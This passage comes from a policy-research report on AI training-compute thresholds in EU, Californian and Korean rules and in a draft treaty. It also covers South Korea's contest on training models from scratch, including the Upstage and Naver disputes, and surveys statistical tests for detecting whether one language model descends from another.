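Aguirre's proposal would also count the training of Mixtral itself. The Commission leaves out the training of a parent model used for distillation, which makes its total much easier to calculate.

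Some researchers would count compute differently. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) favours leaving out open resources. If that includes published weights, a national project would report only its own training. But the paper also argues for including repeated operations and abandoned branches of development, because developers could otherwise hide a large part of their work. On that reading, LatamGPT's total would fall from 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to its own 1.26 × 10²³, plus whatever its developers used on repeated operations and abandoned branches.

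The EU's two compute counts do not fit together perfectly. If a base model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and an outside team added 2 × 10²⁴, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the Act would presume systemic risk. But the team would have added only 22 percent of the base model's compute, so under the one-third rule it would not be the provider, and the original developer would have put a model below the threshold on the market. The Commission could still hold the team responsible by finding a significant change in systemic risk, but it would have to make that case without relying on the compute figures.

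The same problem is larger when several teams modify a model in turn. If one team trained Llama 3.1 70B further with just under a third of its original training compute, and a second team then added just under a third of the new total, cumulative compute would pass 10²⁵ FLOP without either team reaching its own one-third threshold. After ten such steps, cumulative compute would be almost 18 times the original. This assumes that each team compares its run with the model it downloaded. The guidelines do not specify whether the "original model" in a chain is the downloaded model or the first one.

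### California's threshold

California also counts a model's earlier training, but it puts duties only on developers who did a very large amount of training. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also interprets this total as cumulative.

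SB 53 does not define fine-tuning. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier bill described it as adjusting the weights of a trained model, which would include continued pretraining. SB 53 also has a catch-all phrase about material modifications, so it probably doesn't matter whether continued pretraining counts as fine-tuning.

For a national project, the more important definition is that of a frontier developer, a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. Most naturally read, this means the developer must have used more than 10²⁶ operations itself. Suppose a company published a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a national team trained it further with 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount used for LatamGPT. On that reading, the result would be a frontier model, but the team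 would not be a frontier developer and would have no duties under the law.

A prosecutor could argue the opposite, that a team which starts from published weights has "used" the computation behind them. The definition of a developer refers to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the rule that counts the original run's computation toward the model's total. This argument seems strained, and the legislature stated in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A treaty could avoid the dispute by specifying in one sentence whether inherited computation counts toward the developer's total as well as the model's.

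The duties under California's law are about disclosure. A frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, in which they propose their own test for whether a modification is large enough to require a new report. The EU instead gives everyone an approximate figure for how large a modification must be.

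No project compared in this reference comes near California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Colosseum has the highest total, at about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a quarter of that threshold. South Korea's AI Basic Act also imposes safety duties based on cumulative training computation, with the same threshold, so it would not cover these projects on that basis either.

### Changes in 2026

The one-third rule appears not to have changed in 2026, although the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview last updated in October 2026, attributes the amendment to problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists changes including later dates for high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for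 the AI Office. The Commission could revise the one-third rule without amending the Act again, because the rule is in the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

The 10²⁵ threshold is more likely to change. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one. Dozens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

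If the systemic-risk threshold rose to 10²⁶ FLOP, some teams that cannot estimate their base model's training computation could become providers after less training. Nemotron-4, for example, would no longer be classed as a systemic-risk model on the basis of its computation. The fixed limit for modifying it would therefore drop from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, so a team could become a provider after a hundredth as much training, though with lighter duties.

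Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a public research centre with little turnover, the maximum would be €15 million, more than forty times the price LatamGPT's slides give for its continued pretraining. A fine that large seems unlikely. CADE reports that the AI Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail. No public decision seems to have applied the one-third rule to a real model yet, so nobody knows how strictly the Commission will treat a borderline case.

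### The three counts compared

The table applies a per-run count, a relative count and a cumulative count to three real projects and a hypothetical run that trains Llama 3.1 70B on another 15 trillion tokens. The limits come from the MIRI draft's rule on post-training, the Commission's one-third rule and the EU's presumption of systemic risk, respectively. Only the MIRI rule was written as a ban, but a treaty could use any of the three as one.

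| Case | Per-run count (limit 10²³ FLOP) | Relative count (limit one third) | Cumulative count (limit 10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 70B, one pass over the Basque text | 1.8 × 10²¹: under | 0.03%: under | 6.3 × 10²⁴: under |
| LatamGPT | 1.26 × 10²³: over | 2%: under | 6.4 × 10²⁴: under |
| Colosseum 355B | 5.3 × 10²⁴: over | About 30%: under | 2.3 × 10²⁵: over |
| Llama 3.1 70B plus 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴: over | 100%: over | 1.26 × 10²⁵: over |

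Which run is largest depends on how computation is counted. Colosseum and the hypothetical run used similar amounts of new computation. Relative to its base model, the hypothetical run is more than three times as large as Colosseum, but Colosseum has almost twice the total computation.

A per-run count measures the compute the team used in that run, which the team can usually calculate from its own records. Its weakness is that it leaves out the starting model, so 10²³ FLOP counts the same whether a team adds it to BLOOM 7.1B or to a leading model with dangerous skills. It also resets to zero with each new run, unless a separate rule adds the runs together.

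Comparing added compute with the base model's training compute is a good way to tell who did most of a model's training, which the Commission needed to know. As a limit on training, this measure would be counterproductive because it would allow more additional training on stronger base models. If xAI published the weights of Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, anyone could add 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP before reaching one third of the original compute. That addition is about 26 times the compute used to train Switzerland's Apertus 70B.

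A cumulative count of training computation comes closest to measuring how much training contributed to a model's abilities, but a small adaptation barely changes the total. Latxa and LatamGPT differ seventyfold in new computation but only by about 2 percent in total computation. The count also requires figures that may be available only to the base model's developer.

A low cumulative cap, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, would forbid even one further step of training on Llama 3.1 70B, which already exceeds it. A single step in SEA-LION's run covered about 4.2 million tokens and took 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than one three-millionth of the compute Meta had already used. Under the same cap, a team could train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on another 5.8 trillion tokens, far more than any national adaptation in the comparison used. The cap would in effect determine which base models teams could adapt. Raising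 it to 10²⁵ FLOP would leave room for 29 runs the size of LatamGPT's on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but would still prohibit any further training of Nemotron-4, even to add a language such as Maltese.

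## How South Korea judged which models were trained from scratch

The amount of computation used shows how much training a team did, but not whether its model is new or descends from somebody else's. South Korea has had to decide whether real models were new, in a contest its government launched in June 2025 to build a national foundation model. The contest was open only to models that their teams had trained from scratch. In January 2026 the science ministry disqualified one of the country's largest internet companies under this rule. It also cleared a startup that a rival executive had accused of copying a Chinese model.

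### The contest and its rule

*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the contest as a tournament. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The government supports the teams with chips, data and money for recruiting researchers from abroad. The budget is about $350 million. Roughly every six months, the government evaluates the teams and moves the losers' resources to the winners. Each model can earn up to 40 points on benchmarks, 35 from outside experts and 25 from users.

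To stay in the project, a team needs a model that counts as domestic as well as a high score. Digital Today reports that the ministry's guidance requires the developers to have done everything from design to pre-training, and excludes derivatives made by fine-tuning a foreign model. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) translates a more exact statement from the second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, at a briefing in January 2026. He said that a team must initialise the weights and then form them through its own training. Initialising normally means setting the weights to random numbers. Continued pretraining of Llama or Qwen fails this test because it starts from weights that are already trained.

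The rule on architecture (the layout of the network) is less clear. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, the ministry wanted teams to develop their own architectures. Kan and colleagues report that the ministry accepted foreign architectures as long as the team trained the weights itself. This second version is easier to apply, because nearly all language models share the same basic design and an architecture contains nothing a model has learned.

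The Korean rule judges whether a model is new by where its starting weights came from, regardless of how much computation its training used, so it often gives the opposite result from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The table applies the Korean rule to projects from several countries.

| Model | Starting weights | New computation (FLOP) | Korean test | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
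| EstLLM 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 × 10²¹ | Fails | Free |
| LatamGPT | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.26 × 10²³ | Fails | Banned |
| Colosseum 355B | Probably Nemotron-4 340B | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | Fails | Banned |
| Salamandra 7B | Random | 6.0 × 10²³ | Passes | Needs approval |
| Solar Open | Random | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | Passes | Banned |
| Apertus 70B | Random | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Passes | Banned |

The ministry does not object to further training as such. After the first round, an SK Telecom official told The Korea Times that the company planned "additional training" for its own model, which is allowed. Ryu objected to "free-riding on someone else's training experience." The European Commission similarly distinguishes a model's original provider from everyone else, but it does so to decide who is responsible for the paperwork.

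### The accusation against Upstage

On 1 January 2026 Ko Seokhyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had compared the models' normalisation layers and found some of the weights to be 96.8 percent similar, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. If he was right, Upstage had broken the contest's central rule.

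Upstage responded the next day with a public session in Seoul, which it also streamed on YouTube. Its chief executive, Kim Sunghoon, disclosed the model's training records and criticised the statistic, arguing that these weights would look alike in any two models. He compared Ko's finding to noticing that two English dictionaries had similar contents. On 3 January Ko apologised. He said he had gone public before doing further checks because the model was a matter of national discussion.

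Training records can show quite directly whether a model was trained from scratch. A network with random weights starts with a much higher perplexity than a copy of GLM would, so the log of the first few hundred steps should look very different in the two cases. Weights saved early in the run would be harder to fake than the log alone, since others could run them.

The ministry reached the same conclusion in its own evaluation. Ryu said experts had criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom credited the work they drew on, but considered this an ethical shortcoming rather than a reason to fail either model.

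### Why the similarity was misleading

A normalisation layer keeps the signals inside a network at a manageable size. It multiplies each number in the signal by its own weight, and has 4,096 weights in both Solar and GLM. Developers normally start all these weights at 1, and most are positive after training.

Ko's measure was cosine similarity, which treats two lists of weights, a and b, as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

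cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other. For unrelated lists with about as many negative numbers as positive ones, it is usually close to 0, so 0.968 would be strong evidence of copying. But for lists of positive numbers, the result is often close to 1 even when the lists are unrelated.

Suppose three tiny models, A, B and C, have four normalisation weights each. A and B are unrelated, and C is a copy of A after a little more training.

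- A: 0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2
- B: 0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2
- C: 0.81, 1.19, 0.80, 1.21

The products of A's and B's matching weights add up to 4.00, and dividing by the denominator, 4.16, gives a cosine similarity of 0.96. This is close to the figure Ko reported, even though knowing which of A's weights are high doesn't help predict which of B's are.

Subtracting each list's average first fixes this and turns cosine similarity into the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. A becomes −0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and B becomes −0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2. The four products are 0.04, −0.04, −0.04 and 0.04, which add up to zero, so the correlation is 0. The correlation between A and C is 0.999.

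The size of the illusion depends on how much the weights vary. If two unrelated lists have the same average m and the same standard deviation s, their cosine similarity is about

1 ÷ (1 + (s ÷ m)²)

Weights that typically differ from their average by 18 percent will therefore give a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with no copying at all.

Ko's company, Sionic AI, has since revised its technical conclusion. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, published in the GitHub repository solar-vs-glm, repeats the comparison with the averages removed and adds two reference models. INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE is an independent model whose normalisation layers also have 4,096 weights.

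| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Derivative | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The cosine similarities for Phi come from the layer where each pair matched best. Solar and GLM also reached 0.99 in their best-matching layer, so the original method would also have supported an accusation against Microsoft.

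Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. If Upstage had copied GLM, Solar's tenth layer should resemble GLM's tenth layer much more than its thirtieth. But the average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for layers in different positions. The correlations were 0.013 and 0.011, respectively.

INTELLECT-3 would have matched GLM perfectly if its developers had frozen the normalisation weights, so Sionic AI checked whether those weights had changed. More than 90 percent of the values had changed in the first three layers, though by tiny amounts, and fewer than 10 percent had changed in most of the later layers. The match therefore persisted after some training of these weights. But INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned model, so this result does not show that the same test would recognise a derivative after trillions of tokens of continued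 pretraining.

A correlation near zero is weaker evidence of independent training than a correlation near one is of shared descent. Sionic AI compared about 190,000 weights, less than 0.0002 percent of a 100-billion-parameter model, and the company itself concludes that these weights alone cannot settle whether one model descends from another. Its new analysis removed the evidence against Upstage but did not prove that Upstage had trained from scratch. Proving that still required the training records or one of the stronger descent tests that use more of the model.

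### Naver's borrowed encoders

Naver Cloud's entry could process images and sound as well as text. It used encoders, smaller networks that turn images and audio into numbers for the language model. Naver took the vision and audio encoders, with their weights, from Alibaba's Qwen family and kept those weights fixed while it trained the rest of the model.

A panel of ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times. On 15 January 2026 the ministry disqualified Naver for using the weights of an open model, although Naver's model had passed the benchmark evaluation. No statistical test was necessary because Naver had disclosed this use in its technical report. The ministry also eliminated NC AI because of its scores.

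Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones made up only a small part of the system. The ministry said this explanation came after the evaluation closed, and that Naver had never asked about encoders beforehand. Kan and colleagues are more sympathetic to Naver, pointing out that the encoders are separate networks that feed the main model, and that the government clarified what teams could take from open source only after the teams had submitted their entries. Naver accepted the decision and did not apply again.

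Ryu's explanations at the briefing leave it somewhat unclear how continued pretraining would be treated. He told one questioner that using outside encoders was common and that the problem was Naver's use of them "in a frozen state" without updating the weights. This suggests Naver might have passed if it had trained Qwen's encoders further. But The Korea Times also quotes him as saying that a team using an existing model should have tried "to completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with its own data. By that standard, no amount of further training would have been enough. The second statement fits the published rule better.

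Lee Kyung-jeon, a data scientist at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the ministry should reconsider its focus on training from scratch. He thought sovereignty depends on whether a country has the right and the ability to modify and run a model independently. Naver's encoders would have done well by that standard, because their licence was permissive and nobody could take back the copies. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University thought the ministry's decision was predictable because the project aims to avoid technological dependence, but he wanted more concrete criteria.

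### The plan to grade originality, and the August round

Ryu promised to make the standard more specific by giving teams different scores "depending on the degree of direct training." Graded scores would replace a single cutoff, and the ministry would have to choose how to measure the degree of training. If it used the share of weights that a team trained, LatamGPT could get close to full marks. If it used computation, LatamGPT would get almost none, because its developers added only 2 percent to the computation used to train Llama. Naver would probably have scored well on either measure, since it had trained the main language model itself.

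By June 2026 the ministry had consulted the companies to prevent another dispute, according to Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?*. At the end of July the ministry still planned to grade how fully each team had trained its model from scratch, using separate indicators, according to 유 (2026), *독파모 2차 평가 초읽기···정예팀 4곳의 막판 '필승 전략'*, on the Korean news site Newsway.

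The scores published in August contain no such grades. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, lists three categories for the expert evaluation: strategy and technology, achievements and plans, and wider effects. The experts also checked a "minimum standard for originality". The ministry thus seems to have kept a pass mark, though it is unclear what happened to the scale.

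Originality did not decide the second round. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, while Motif Technologies, a startup that had joined after Naver's exit, was eliminated. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif's model scored highest of the four on a leading international benchmark index, and that Ryu attributed its elimination to lower marks for usability and applicability. Motif objected, and the ministry defended its criteria by saying the companies had agreed to them (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

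In September the government considered whether to continue the contest, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. It decided to continue. A third evaluation in February 2027 will select the final two teams, and a separate programme will cover more advanced models, according to 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진*.

### Using the Korean experience in an agreement

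The Upstage dispute lasted three days, and Ko apologised the day after Upstage opened its records. Kim also rebutted the statistic in that session, so it is hard to tell whether the records or the rebuttal persuaded people. But only the records could show how Upstage had trained the model. Inspectors under an agreement should therefore ask for training logs and early copies of the weights before they rely on a comparison of finished models. If they do use a statistic, they should first test it on pairs of models whose history they know, which Ko did not do. Under the draft treaty, a similar mistake could lead one government to accuse another of secretly trying to build superintelligence.

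A model's answers alone provide even less evidence of how it was trained than its weights do. During the August round, some people suspected teams of training their models to do well on the benchmarks. The company that runs the main index found no evidence of systematic memorisation, but an industry source objected that the company sees only the finished model's output, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*.

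Developers' incentives in Korea were unusually helpful to the judges. Upstage wanted to prove that its model was new, so it gained by opening its files. Naver had disclosed in its own report that it used Qwen's weights, which it might not have done if it had expected disqualification. If an agreement permitted adaptation but banned new models of the same size, developers would instead want to prove that their models were adapted from existing ones, and a developer hiding a new model would have a reason to invent a history for it. For runs between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft would give developers the same incentive as in Korea to prove that a model was new, because it allows those runs only if they start from random weights.

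Korea's test also covers only the starting weights. A treaty inspector with proof that a model began as Llama would still not know how many tokens the developer had trained it on since then. A developer could therefore disguise a new training run even if the base model was genuine.

Korea's strictness about components also cannot simply carry over to an agreement that limits AI training. The ministry treated one borrowed part as enough to disqualify a system, which suits a contest about independence. If an agreement classed any system with a borrowed part as an adaptation, a developer could train a large new language model, attach a small published encoder and claim the more lenient treatment for adaptations. Drafters could prevent this by applying the test of origin separately to each component the developer trains.

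## Testing whether a model descends from its declared base

Suppose an agreement permitted adaptation, and a government declared that it had built its model from Llama 3.1 70B. Inspectors could check the claim with a descent test, a statistical comparison that shows whether a developer trained one model's weights from another's. Researchers designed most of these tests to catch companies that pass off a published model as their own. Inspectors would often need them to confirm that a model is an adaptation, which changes which errors matter. A false match in a copyright dispute leads to a false accusation, as happened with Solar Open, but under an agreement it could let a model trained from scratch pass as an adaptation.

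### Why descent leaves a trace

One weight matrix in a mid-sized model can hold 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, and two independent random initializations of it typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.0002 of zero. Training moves the weights a limited distance from their starting values, and nothing makes separate runs move towards the same arrangement.

Much of that arrangement is arbitrary. A layer contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights, and swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change what the model computes. If unit 500 in a base model responds to French verbs, that unit normally stays at position 500 in a descendant, whereas an independently trained model may have a similar unit at position 9,000, or none at all.

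A network's random starting weights also affect its behaviour. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to untrained networks with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A network with 1.2 billion weights predicted one token for up to 10 percent of the texts. Changing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the starting weights, changed which token the network favoured. After training on ordinary web text, a smaller network's responses still correlated weakly with those it gave before training.

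### A test based on shuffling

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned the arbitrary order of hidden units into a test with a known error rate. An inspector measures how similar the base model A is to the suspect model B, with all units in their actual order. The inspector then shuffles A's units at random T times and measures the similarity again each time. If the models are independent, A's actual order should match B no better than a random one. Leaving aside the rule for breaking ties, the usual p-value for such a test is

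p = (1 + number of shuffled copies that match B at least as well as A does) ÷ (T + 1)

A low p-value means that independent models would rarely match so well.

Suppose a layer has four hidden units with two weights each, and B is A after some further training.

- A: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1)
- B: (0.9, 0.2), (−0.1, 1.1), (−1.0, 0.1), (0.2, −0.8)

Multiplying the matching weights and adding up the products gives 0.9 + 1.1 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 3.8. Four units have just 24 possible orders, so we can try them all. The next best order gives 2.1, so the actual order ranks first out of 24 and p is 1/24, or about 0.04. Real layers have far more possible orders, but an inspector would still need a million shuffles to reach a p-value of one in a million. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by using similarity measures whose distribution for independent models is known in advance.

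The p-value is exact if A's training treated all hidden units alike, which ordinary training algorithms do. It doesn't matter what text either developer used, and two models don't count as dependent just because they were trained on identical data.

The researchers applied the test to 21 models with Llama 2's architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. One of the models was Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. That was 37.5 percent of Llama 2's own training, slightly more than the European Commission's one-third threshold.

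A developer can easily defeat this version of the test by reordering a model's units. If the developer of B reorders its units as 4, 1, 2, 3, the similarity falls to 0.4. Six of the 24 orders now match at least as well, and p rises to 0.25, although B works exactly as before. A developer can also use reordering to fake descent, which matters more for an agreement. The developer of a new model could download Llama and reorder the new model's units to match Llama's as closely as possible. The actual order would then match better than the shuffled ones, and the test would falsely indicate descent. The exact p-value doesn't apply in this case, because the developer has used A's weights to arrange B.

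Zhu and colleagues have another test that aligns the hidden units of the two models before comparing them, so reordering the units should not affect the result. This test does not give exact p-values, but its results on 141 independent pairs behaved like p-values. On every related pair they were close to zero, even after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch.

This test also works across different architectures and can examine each part of a model separately. The researchers used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1 8B from which Meta had made each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The dispute over Naver's encoders suggests that an agreement should judge the origin of each component separately, which would require a test of this kind.

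### Comparing weights despite disguises

Reordering units is one of several ways to change a model's weights without changing its answers. HuRef, a method from 2024, looks for quantities that such changes leave alone, which its developers call invariant terms. For example, the attention mechanism relates each token to earlier ones using a query matrix Q and a key matrix K. In a simplified version, only their product QKᵀ affects the result. If a developer rotates both matrices by R, the product stays the same:

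(QR)(KR)ᵀ = QRRᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ

HuRef compares products of this kind by cosine similarity. Zhu and colleagues found other alterations that evade it.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, try to undo changes that disguise a model's origin before they compare the weights. They start with the embeddings, the rows of numbers that represent tokens, and keep only the tokens that both vocabularies contain. Each column of the embedding table corresponds to one dimension of the signal inside the network. An algorithm pairs the two models' columns to maximize their total similarity, ignoring sign. This identifies any dimensions that were reordered or had their signs reversed.

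The method then applies the same pairing to the query and key matrices in every layer. It compares each matrix with its counterpart in the other model using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the parts of one matrix are to each other and checks whether the other matrix has the same pattern. Rotating or rescaling a matrix doesn't change this pattern. The final score is the average over all layers, and the comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

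Eight descendants of Llama 2 7B scored between 96.8 and 99.99 out of 100 with AWM, while eight unrelated models of the same size scored at most 0.8. The lowest-scoring descendant was Llama2-ko-7b, a Korean adaptation, so adding Korean barely affected the score. The highest score among 90 pairs of unrelated models was 1.5.

### Spectral fingerprints

A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Reordering or rotating the units doesn't change them. A spectral fingerprint summarises the singular values of a model's matrices.

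*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) calculates one number for each matrix in a model, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. It then correlates two models' sequences of these numbers, ordered from the first layer to the last. The paper tests its framework on more than 110 pairs. The correlation clearly separated models that share a base from all others, but it also gave higher scores to models of different sizes from the same series, such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, than to unrelated models. An intermediate score can therefore mean that two models come from the same company, even if neither descends from the other.

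He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, measure how evenly a matrix spreads its stretching over different directions. They take the largest singular values of one matrix per layer, scale them to add up to 1, and compute

f = exp(−Σ σᵢ log σᵢ)

where σᵢ are the scaled values. Four equal values give f = 4, and f approaches 1 if a single value dominates. The researchers average f over eight groups of layers and compare two models by the squared correlation of their eight numbers.

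Qwen2.5-7B and its heavily trained programming version, Qwen2.5-Coder, scored 0.97 out of 1. In a larger test with a threshold of 0.9, the method detected 27 of 30 related pairs but also matched 4 of 90 unrelated pairs. That false-match rate of 4.4 percent is too high for an inspector to rely on the method alone. A developer who wanted to imitate a declared base would also have only eight numbers to match.

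### Comparing what happens inside the models

Other methods compare the two models' activations, the signals that pass between layers. REEF gives both models the same texts and measures how similar their activations are using centered kernel alignment (CKA). But two competent models may represent the same text in similar ways even if they share no history. When Zeng and colleagues ran REEF on unrelated pairs, the average score was between 42 and 47 out of 100. OpenLLaMA 13B scored 96 against Llama 2 13B, although the two are independent.

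SeedPrint, a method from Li and colleagues, feeds both models random vectors instead of ordinary text and finds the output dimensions that are unusually high in both. For each of these dimensions, it measures how similarly the two models rank the inputs, and then tests whether the correlations are higher than chance would produce. A p-value below 0.01 counts as evidence of descent.

To distinguish descent from similar training data, the researchers trained small models from different random seeds on the same web text in the same order. SeedPrint matched each trained model only to its own random initial weights. The researchers then continued training two of the models on children's stories or computer code, and compared the resulting models with one of the two originals. The table gives p-values for SeedPrint and similarity scores for the older methods. The "Intrinsic" method compares how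 widely the attention weights vary in each layer.

| Further training | Descends from the base? | SeedPrint p-value | Intrinsic | REEF | HuRef, raw weights | HuRef, invariant terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Yes | 8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Stories | No | 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.658 | 0.332 | 0.012 |
| Code | Yes | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹ | 0.489 | 0.557 | 0.585 | 0.123 |
| Code | No | 0.83 | 0.445 | 0.580 | 0.301 | 0.026 |

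Li and colleagues conclude that the older methods largely track how similar the models' training data is. The evidence is strongest for Intrinsic, which gave 0.95 to an unrelated model trained on stories and only 0.489 to a true descendant trained on code. REEF also scored the descendant trained on code below the unrelated model. HuRef doesn't seem to have mistaken shared data for descent, but its signal of descent faded after training on code. It distinguished the models correctly after training on stories, and it still scored the descendant trained on code above the unrelated model, but too low to count as a match.

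### Working from outputs alone

A government might let inspectors question a model but refuse to hand over its weights. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, give each model 250 fixed prompts and list the 20 tokens it considers most likely to come next. For each prompt they divide the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either:

similarity = |F_A ∩ F_B| ÷ |F_A ∪ F_B|

where F_A and F_B are the two lists. Two lists with 11 tokens in common contain 29 different tokens altogether, so the similarity is 0.38. The main version of the method reads these lists from a layer near the end of the network, but it works at least as well with the final output.

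Pairs of models trained on identical data, but with no shared weights, scored 0.48 on average. Models fine-tuned from a known base averaged 0.39 against that base, and pairs with no known relationship averaged 0.22. There were only three pairs in each of the first two groups, but the result is a serious problem for a descent test, because a new model that a government trained on the same text as a published model could score higher than one adapted from the published model.

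TokenPrint did better at narrowing down the candidates. For five models whose base was publicly known, it always ranked the true base in the top two of 33 candidates, but ranked it first only once. The wrong answers were mostly close relatives, such as the chat version of the same base.

A model's outputs carry traces of its individual history. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, could distinguish texts from models trained on the same data, in some cases when only the random seed differed. These traces help identify a known model, but they don't establish which model another one came from. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, come closer to a usable test of descent. They search for odd prompts on which the base model ranks one token only slightly above another, then check whether the suspect model ranks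 them the same way. On five base models and about 700 fine-tuned or compressed versions, they report high detection rates and almost no false matches. The descendants they missed tended to have lost much of their general ability.

The newest method of this type, *SetPrint* (2026), compares how two models' answers change when a question is reworded, and it outperforms earlier methods that also need no training. But inspectors who can get the weights, as they could under the draft treaty, have little reason to rely on answers instead.

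### After billions and trillions of further tokens

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights very little, so almost any method can recognise a fine-tuned descendant. Descendants made by continued pretraining are much harder to recognise. Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with five models, which the table lists by the number of training tokens their developers added.

| Model | Further tokens | SeedPrint p-value | Intrinsic | REEF | HuRef, raw weights | HuRef, invariant terms |
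|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 1 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 1 × 10⁻⁹⁶ | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Meditron | 48 billion | 0.0005 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.002 | 0.948 | 0.995 | 0.686 | 0.337 |

SeedPrint recognised all five, but by a much smaller margin after heavy training. Its p-value for Code Llama was a fifth of the 0.01 threshold. The researchers have not tested models above 7 billion parameters. (Where the paper's table lists Meditron, its text names a Chinese Llama trained on 13 billion further tokens.) REEF's high scores are little evidence of descent here, because it also gives high scores to some unrelated models.

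AWM has the best evidence at trillions of tokens. Zeng and colleagues tested it on ten models whose developers had continued pretraining on between 500 billion and 5.5 trillion tokens. They measured how many standard deviations each score lay from the average for unrelated pairs. Six of the ten show the pattern:

| Model | Base model | Further tokens | AWM | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
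| Code Llama 7B | Llama 2 7B | 520 billion | 251 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Code Llama Python 70B | Llama 2 70B | 620 billion | 233 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
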